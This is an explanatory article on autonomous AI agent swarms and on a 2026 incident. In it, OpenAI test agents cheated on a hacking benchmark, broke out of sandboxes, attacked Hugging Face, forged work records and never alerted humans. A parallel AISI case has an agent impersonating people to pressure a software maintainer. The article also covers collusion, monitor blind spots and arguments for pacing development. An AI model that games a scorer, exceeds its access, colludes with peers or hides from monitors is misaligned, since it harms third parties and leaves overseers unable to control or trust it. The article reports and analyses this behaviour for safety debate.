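# Agent swarms: how groups of autonomous AI agents fail, how much damage one release could do, and whether developers can slow down

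## What an agent swarm is and how it differs from a single assistant

An agent swarm is a group of AI agents that work at the same time and share information or divide work. An agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can take many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Some swarms are a handful of agents repairing a website. The largest swarm a developer has described in detail, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), had roughly 10,000 agents working on one mathematics problem. People also use "swarm" for flocks of drones and networks of fake social media accounts, but here it means only software agents.

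The term became widely known in the autumn of 2026 through explainers such as CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, after agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. Most people still picture AI as a chatbot, so a swarm is easier to understand as a chatbot with a few things added.

### From a chatbot to a group with no boss

Take one small job. An online shop has forty reported bugs in its code, and someone has to fix them.

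A programmer using a chatbot pastes faulty code and its error message into a window, and the model, a large neural network that produces text in response to text, returns a corrected version. The model does not change the codebase itself, so the programmer copies the correction back, runs the tests and decides whether to keep it.

An agent uses the same kind of model, but the software around it treats some of the model's output as commands. The model writes a command to open the checkout file, and the software opens it and feeds the contents back to the model as new text. The model then writes an edit and a command to run the tests, receives the list of failures, and tries again, perhaps fifty times. Google's *Agente do Antigravity*, a page of developer documentation, describes a product in which one request starts an agent that reasons, runs code, manages files and browses the web inside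 its own sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching anything outside. Permissions determine whether the agent can change the live shop or only a copy of its code, and whether it can use the open internet or the company's passwords. The programmer now reviews the finished changes and may never look at the steps in between.

A single agent still has to work through forty bugs more or less in order, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. One remedy is to use an orchestrator, an agent that reads the forty reports and starts a subagent for each, giving it a written task and a separate copy of the code. Each subagent fixes its bug, reports back and stops, and the orchestrator combines the fixes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a research tool called Claude Science that works this way. R&D World reported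 that a coordinating agent in the tool starts specialist subagents, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations before the results reach the user. Current models handle this arrangement well because, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent can treat another agent as one more tool that takes a defined request and returns a defined result.

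Without an orchestrator, the agents have to organise themselves. Each gets the same instruction, to fix the shop's bugs, and access to a message board. The message board can be any shared place where agents leave notes for each other, such as a forum, a group chat, a folder of files or comments in the code. One agent posts that it has taken the checkout bug. Another posts that the tax error and the rounding error have the same cause, so the agent working on the rounding error can move on to another bug.

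Anthropic tried something close to this in an experiment published in August 2026. It gave each of 45 agents a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and the same prompt, which told them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each flaw was real and new. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, though nobody had assigned specialities. Anthropic also found that models handle this arrangement less well than the orchestrated kind when their work overlaps, because they have trouble treating other agents as long-lived peers with goals of their own.

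Companies apply the word "swarm" to both designs. OpenClaw's *Swarms*, a design document for a piece of agent software, defines a swarm as many subagents that a script directs, which is about as far from leaderless as a group can get. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. The boundary can be as thin as a sentence in a prompt. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, every group had the same machines and the same forum, and in some of them the prompt simply named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. (It made little difference. The games were bad either way.)

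So it makes more sense to count both as swarms, along with groups that nobody planned. To form a group, agents need only a place to leave notes that other agents will read, and a developer can provide one by accident. OpenAI, for example, had meant to keep the agents in the July attack apart.

### What changes with numbers

The reason to use many agents is speed. If the forty bugs are independent, forty subagents can fix them all in about the time one agent needs to fix the slowest one. Using many agents also has other effects, most of them less desirable.

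An agent's notes can remain in use after the agent is gone. The subagent that repaired the tax module may stop running within an hour, but agents that start work the next day will still see its line in the shared log, "tax module checked, no further problems". Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this happening in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and pursue common goals. After every 40 actions, an agent there chooses what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it, and after enough rounds the file keeps the agent's conclusions but loses the doubts attached to them.

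In one Village project, the agents built a website for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent back a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and wrote into memory that all future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign they were telling prospective users that Heifer's staff relied on the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Each agent could start from what the last one had written down, so no single agent had to invent the whole falsehood. The Village is a field site with no control group, so we can't tell from this case how often such things happen.

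A chatbot gets its instructions from its user and the company that set it up, but much of what an agent in a swarm reads comes from other agents. A message such as "please undo your change to the login page" looks the same whether its sender is right, mistaken or under an attacker's control. Anthropic tested how well its models sort good messages from bad. An agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using only the reports of four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a careful reader could identify the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models, Anthropic's mid-range line, fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5, a more powerful model, stayed near 85%. Better models are therefore harder to fool, at least by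 this fairly simple kind of liar.

Forty agents are also often copies of one model, whereas forty programmers would each bring their own habits to the job. Copying makes swarms affordable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the huge cost of training one model over millions of running copies. But copies in the same situation tend to do the same thing. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name. Choosing the same name is harmless, but misreading a bug report in the same way is worse, particularly if the agent that reviews the fix is another copy.

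Swarms are also hard for people to oversee. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though those systems will soon be dealing with each other. People can't easily make up for this by monitoring a swarm, because it produces so much output. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages in the roughly 88 hours they took to solve their mathematics problem, or between eight and nine a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Reading every message would still not be enough, because the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or some 48,000 for every message sent. Most of what they wrote was presumably working that never went to another agent.

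Software can read the agents' records in place of a person, but if it examines one agent's record at a time, it can still miss a plan that several agents carry out in harmless-looking pieces. For this reason, some researchers argue that a group of safe agents can be unsafe.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

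Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but still get in each other's way. The researchers trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on a rule from India of pulling over to the left. Each model followed a good rule, but when they shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

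In a conflict, the agents have different goals and end up with one outcome when another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Hammond and colleagues cite an earlier test in which language models shared a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models exhausted it in nearly half of the runs. Anthropic produced a conflict much closer to the shop's codebase. It told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. They soon began disabling one another's accounts and killing one another's processes.

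Collusion is cooperation where people do not want it. The standard case is a market, and Hammond and colleagues point to pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. Anthropic set three to eight agents to sell the same goods at the same wholesale cost, each for its own profit, and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through the public listings. Collusion can also describe agents outside any market whose cooperation harms others or breaks their rules, and this sense matters most for swarms.

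Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which stem from incentives that more capable agents may pursue more effectively. These three types don't cover every failure. The inflated story about Heifer International arose because agents were bad at checking what they had inherited, not because their goals clashed or they cooperated in forbidden ways. Hammond and colleagues put such failures, which come from incompetence or vulnerability, in a separate list of risk factors.

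### How large swarms are in 2026

Anyone with the right subscription can now start a small swarm. Google offers its swarm feature as a preview in Antigravity, its programming environment. In a Google demonstration there earlier in the year, 93 agents in seven roles wrote an operating system in 12 hours. mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026), which takes its figures from Google's engineering blog, puts the cost at $916.92. When that article appeared, the feature was included in a $200-a-month plan.

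In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had found an unknown enzyme system in DNA data. The system has a pattern of repeated DNA similar to that of CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that researchers had prompted around 950 agents to search a massive database. The finding soon became contentious, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). The number of agents is a poor guide to how closely they worked together, because a database splits easily into parts and agents that each search one part may have little need to communicate.

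OpenAI's project did depend on communication. Its agents tried to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and showed them that result. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and add them to new prompts, so the instructions people gave the agents were partly the agents' own work. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. The proof showed that the equations can break down, which settled one of the seven Millennium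 Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

A swarm of that size is still an exception. In October OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to hundreds of other open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates from the computing time that each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, which is far too little to run 10,000 agents. A lot of hard work therefore doesn't seem to require a huge swarm, and whether a developer runs one depends as much on money as on what is technically possible.

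### What a developer can slow down

Much of the argument over swarms is about pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. A developer can slow a model's training, its use inside the company, or its release to the public.

In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI used a model internally before it had finished training or releasing it. Training began on August 28. OpenAI put the agents to work on September 1 and switched them to a further-trained version partway through. When the company announced the proof on September 8, training was still going on and the public had no access to the model, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted. By then, thousands of copies had done several days of work, and nobody outside the company could have used or examined the model. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that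 it would use what it learned about the model to "guide and pace" further advances, which could refer to training, internal use or public release.

"Release" here means any step that gives a model access to real systems or real users, not just public release. A company can release a model internally by letting agents act on its working code and servers. It can also sell access as a paid service, which it can later switch off, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. A company can also use a model internally without releasing it, as long as the agents stay inside a sandbox. OpenAI, for instance, let its mathematics agents read a stored copy of the internet and said it kept them isolated and monitored throughout.

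Slowing training, internal use and public release protects against different things. Slower training delays the creation of a more capable model. Limits on internal use keep an existing model away from the company's own systems and from the work of building its successor. A later public release gives outside users more time to prepare, but it doesn't restrain agents already running inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an internal research model.

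## How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI trained that model, which it calls Internal Model 1 (IM1), to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents. It never meant to release IM1 to the public, and only a small number of its staff used the model, for research. In July 2026, the agents were supposed to take a hacking test, each alone in a sandbox, but about 1,200 agents found a way to talk to one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

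Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts that appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' own messages and records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

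### Notes in a software store

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training process strengthens behaviour that earned high scores. OpenAI ran these tasks in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package store hosted on OpenAI's own systems. Many sandboxes used the same store with the same login, so one agent could read what another had left there.

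On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It kept trying for a long time, and while trying unsuccessfully to get to the internet through Artifactory, it happened to write a file to the store. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have a copy, so it left a note with the file's name and the request "upload if found!"

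By 13 May, other agents had found notes like this one and were adding their own. OpenAI explained in its technical report that the shared login allowed agents to write to the store, so they didn't have to break into anything. By 26 May, agents had used information from this message board to get onto the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and several cases of forbidden internet access.

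The programmer Simon Willison compiled a timeline from a talk that OpenAI later gave at the Black Hat security conference. According to that timeline, the company began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier models had left there. The description matches IM1.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to a test whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic caused a complete Artifactory outage. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, took Artifactory offline and brought up a clean copy the following day, which also wiped the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July.

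Some OpenAI employees had seen the message board in late May, and others had seen it on 27 June. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The company therefore treated the episode as a software vulnerability, closed the route the agents had used, and restarted the tests with agents whose training had overlapped with the period when the old board existed.

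### A test with impossible questions

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, agents could use only the intended flaw, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI wanted to measure the models at full strength, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also gave some agents enough budget to run for days.

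Some of these tasks have no solution, because a flaw can be real and still give an attacker no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI reviewed its own results and found that none of its models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The two figures may be compatible, since a model could sometimes have reached the flag by an unintended route. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so the board was used mostly by agents that were stuck.

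OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these runs, and most of them never joined the board. The agent that started the board had worked for hours on a task whose flaw was of no use to it, because the program discarded the only output the flaw could affect. It had also noticed traces of other agents in the rebuilt Artifactory and found that it could create folders there. Late on 8 July, it created a folder whose name was a short plea for ideas. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task.

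Other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, but the new one grew much faster. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), "OH MY GOD! We've found other agents!"

That same night, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was right, so any agent could have passed by submitting the one it had calculated. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that a scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen the flag for its own task, because the evidence was now in its record. Most of what the group did from then on, including the attack on Hugging Face, was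 an attempt to get past the check they expected.

### How the group organised itself

Between 8 and 13 July, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board. Questions and requests were common on the first evening. One agent might ask another for details of a method, and the other might reply that its method was different but it could review a draft. Agents with the same task formed teams. Some offered trades, such as watching a peer's equipment if the peer would watch theirs.

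The agents also invented conventions. When the main list of messages became too long to read easily, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a different agent did the same, apparently independently, and this time others copied it.

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with PHASEONE10841's task arrived with a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The second agent reasoned that it should delegate rather than own everything, and it became the board's main coordinator, though nobody had appointed it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, several hundred in total. The agents that accepted them often passed part of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at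 random, nine had at some point received work that led back to this coordinator.

Most of the work was research into fooling the scorer. Some of the experiments could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, but agents still volunteered. One that had little budget left agreed, at a peer's urging, to try to force a restart of its own machine. It promised to report the result but never did. Over the next ten minutes the others grew increasingly alarmed, then declared the loss permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test.

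The coordinator later assigned recruiters to the search for volunteers. They persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to run experiments that would benefit the others. One recruit promised to take down its own target program, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that the recruit was already poisoned and had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The recruit wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that it should go ahead out of fairness. These experiments gave the group information that no agent could have gathered alone.

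Conflicts were common too. Agents overwrote one another's files, and some ignored requests to pause. To avoid wrecking shared equipment, agents adopted commands such as HOLD, VETO and GO, which sometimes worked well. When a teammate fell silent, one agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing the teammate's missing file. The teammate thanked it on returning. Another agent gave the whole board about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took the silence as consent.

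On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys and began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

### The attack of 10 to 13 July

By 8 July, agents were trying to fetch material for their tasks from Hugging Face. On 9 July, the agent that founded the board discovered a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had a login. This request appears to have started the search for logins, and an agent found some the next morning. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used logins that people had left exposed online, along with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run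 commands on 41 of its servers, read private data and download four private code repositories.

At first, only about a fifth of the agents on the board took part in the attack. Early on 11 July, one of them showed that a way of breaking in worked, and within hours more than 90% of the 533 agents that were well established on the board by then were taking part. Hundreds dropped other projects to join. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on IM1. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the hacking filters that apply when OpenAI's customers use it.

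Few of these agents needed orders to join. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. By this classification, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if many of them were wrong. The main coordinator handed out some of the work, but other agents were leading the attack.

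The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its instructions were to exploit the test's target, not Hugging Face, and that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". It paused, but another agent then posted GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

The sender had no more authority than the recipient. Agents on the board used GO mainly to avoid collisions, by signalling that they were ready and would not get in each other's way. The hesitating agent had questioned whether it had any right to be on Hugging Face's systems at all, but it accepted GO as the answer. Signed messages would not have prevented this, because a signature shows who sent a message, not whether the sender was entitled to give permission.

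Some agents refused to take part. One read what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and would not join in. According to OpenAI, a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent, which had access to someone's email credentials, suggested writing politely to the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents on the board to consent or veto. A peer vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. The peer was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face logins and the first way in, so an agent could object to one kind of misconduct after taking part in another.

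These refusals hardly slowed the group, because an agent that refused stopped only its own work. None of them told a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling one. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone, but none of them looked for a way.

At least a fifth of the agents also showed interest in altering the records of their own work, and about 7% managed to make small test forgeries. They aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

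### From the break-in to the disclosures

OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including all the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Several noted that their logins no longer worked, and waited.

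Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator control of a cluster of research computers. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access there.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in, and that its investigation had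 turned up the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered the alarm, not their attack on Hugging Face. If they had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might well have learned of its role in the attack from Hugging Face.

The first disclosure left many people unsatisfied. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that others in the industry were pressing the company for a fuller account, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions by saying the investigation was still under way. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it five weeks after the disclosure. In the meantime, it shut down IM1 and paused some of its other training.

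### The causes that OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI found it in IM1's training as well as in the test. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could try out but not inspect. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward, so training strengthened the behaviour. Over one training run that contributed to IM1, OpenAI saw a rise in attempts to find hidden files and probe the surrounding system.

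The two accounts differ slightly on why the agents cheated. OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, but say the two aims were often hard to tell apart.

The agents rarely gave up. They were more likely to end up on the board when the task was harder and when they did more reasoning. OpenAI had trained IM1 to persist, which is useful when a task has a solution, but an agent that never gives up on an impossible task will eventually run out of permitted things to try.

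OpenAI's most interesting explanation is that its agents learned to communicate without permission because cooperation had helped them in training where it was allowed. The company trains its models to divide a task among subagents, which exchange messages through an official tool, and it believes the habit generalised from there. When it reviewed its training records, it found rare cases in which agents without that tool had found other ways to communicate. Typically, one agent would leave a note as a memory aid for itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. In one of the training runs behind IM1, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

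This is plausible, but a rise over a single training run can't establish it. IM1 was also training while the first message board existed, so it may have picked up the habit from agents that were already using the board. The habit also didn't start with IM1, since the first note came a month before Willison's date for the start of its training. Researchers could test the explanations by training a similar model without any subagent tasks and checking whether it still looked for other agents.

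Subagent training might also help explain why agents adopted one another's goals. A good subagent readily carries out tasks from another agent, and on the board this readiness left agents open to instructions from any peer that sounded confident. One agent wrote that its task had originally been an exploit challenge but that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that collaborative training could explain why agents took assignments from one another, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

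All four patterns describe the models, but people also made mistakes. OpenAI uses a second system to read agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not extended this chain-of-thought monitoring to these tests. It says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, and concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company's report for including almost no verbatim reasoning from the models or from employees. The missing employee reasoning is the more serious gap. The independent report includes plenty of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI's report does not explain why staff who had identified the message board on 27 June advised letting the test continue.

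### What the outside investigators could examine

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. That excluded the message boards from May and the week in which agents moved through OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also barred them from examining how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The investigators could not run IM1 themselves.

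OpenAI could also remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing.

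Within those limits, the evidence is fairly complete, though it wasn't at first. By their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to hold only about 30% of the relevant activity. They pointed out the gap, and OpenAI eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. When the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random, they could trace 93 to the exact action that had sent them and nearly all the others to a particular agent.

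Nobody could read all of this, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens each. The investigators therefore left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on. They checked samples by hand and found errors, some only after a while. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it summarised a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making the deception clear. The investigators saw no specific sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

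Some findings are therefore more reliable than others. The figure of 1,200 agents on the board comes largely from a simple text search, while the figure of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of which agents took part. Descriptions of the agents' motives and of how well they coordinated depend even more on the model's judgement, and the investigators warn that it may have exaggerated the coordination.

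### A similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario" and said it needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. Less than two weeks after the attack ended, another company's model did something similar on a much smaller scale.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running hacking challenges on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities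 to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

Agents in separate runs also cooperated. One left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

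Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox. It also describes no agents like the coordinators and recruiters on OpenAI's board. Its staff stopped every run within an hour of the first alert on 28 July, although the activity had begun three days earlier. But in both cases the agents faced a hard task, and some left notes that agents in other runs found and used. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole cause.

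The AISI case makes it harder to blame the behaviour on OpenAI's training alone, since Anthropic trained Mythos 5. But it doesn't refute OpenAI's theory about subagents, because Anthropic's models also work in teams and may have had similar training. AISI saw only a few events under unusual conditions, and it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

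## The case for slowing the development of more capable agents

OpenAI called the July attack an outlier. Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, thinks every leading AI company should act as if the attack had happened to it. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing the industry down, which were the attack and that AI had begun to speed up AI development. In the industry, "frontier" means the most capable current models and the few companies that build them.

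Amodei counts delay as a real cost. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His argument for accepting the cost comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Models are becoming more capable faster than developers are learning to control them.
2. Agents can already act together in ways nobody asked for.
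3. A group with the same faults and greater abilities could do far more harm.
4. Developers could use extra time to make models safer.
5. Developers should therefore slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

### The evidence behind the argument

Amodei says capabilities began to rise drastically faster in about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. That is weak evidence because a company can ship far more code without getting better models much sooner. METR produced more direct evidence in November, when it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei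 outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

AI could speed up safety work as well as capabilities work, so faster progress doesn't by itself mean that safety is falling behind. The evidence for a gap is largely the judgement of insiders who see both kinds of work. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes one of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. He believes that no company has solved monitoring and alignment (getting models to pursue what people intend) well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

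Amodei relies on the July attack to show that agents can act together unasked. He describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task, which goes further than the evidence. Some agents did sacrifice their own chances for the group, but most of those that joined the attack seem to have done so to get information about the scorer, which also means the target was related to their task. Still, his argument requires only that agents join forces for a purpose nobody gave them, and hundreds did. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

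He then imagines the same misbehaviour in more capable agents and worries that such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. This assumes that agents' abilities will keep rising while their behaviour stays about as bad as in July.

Amodei has changed his mind about the value of extra time. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time could barely act as agents and were incapable of serious deception or hacking. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He now believes that even an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give the public time to debate how society should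 use the technology.

Anthropic has since given a small example of how a company might use the time. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei says this helped the company move staff into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Such work is directly relevant to swarms because the July agents took control of OpenAI's own package store before they attacked anyone else. But fixing known kinds of security flaws is easier than training a model that wouldn't look for them.

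### The employees' letter

Amodei's title echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), and Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

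The signatories wrote that the world may need the option to buy time to deal with new risks, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the technology site Notebookcheck, they wanted a way to coordinate a verifiable global slowdown.

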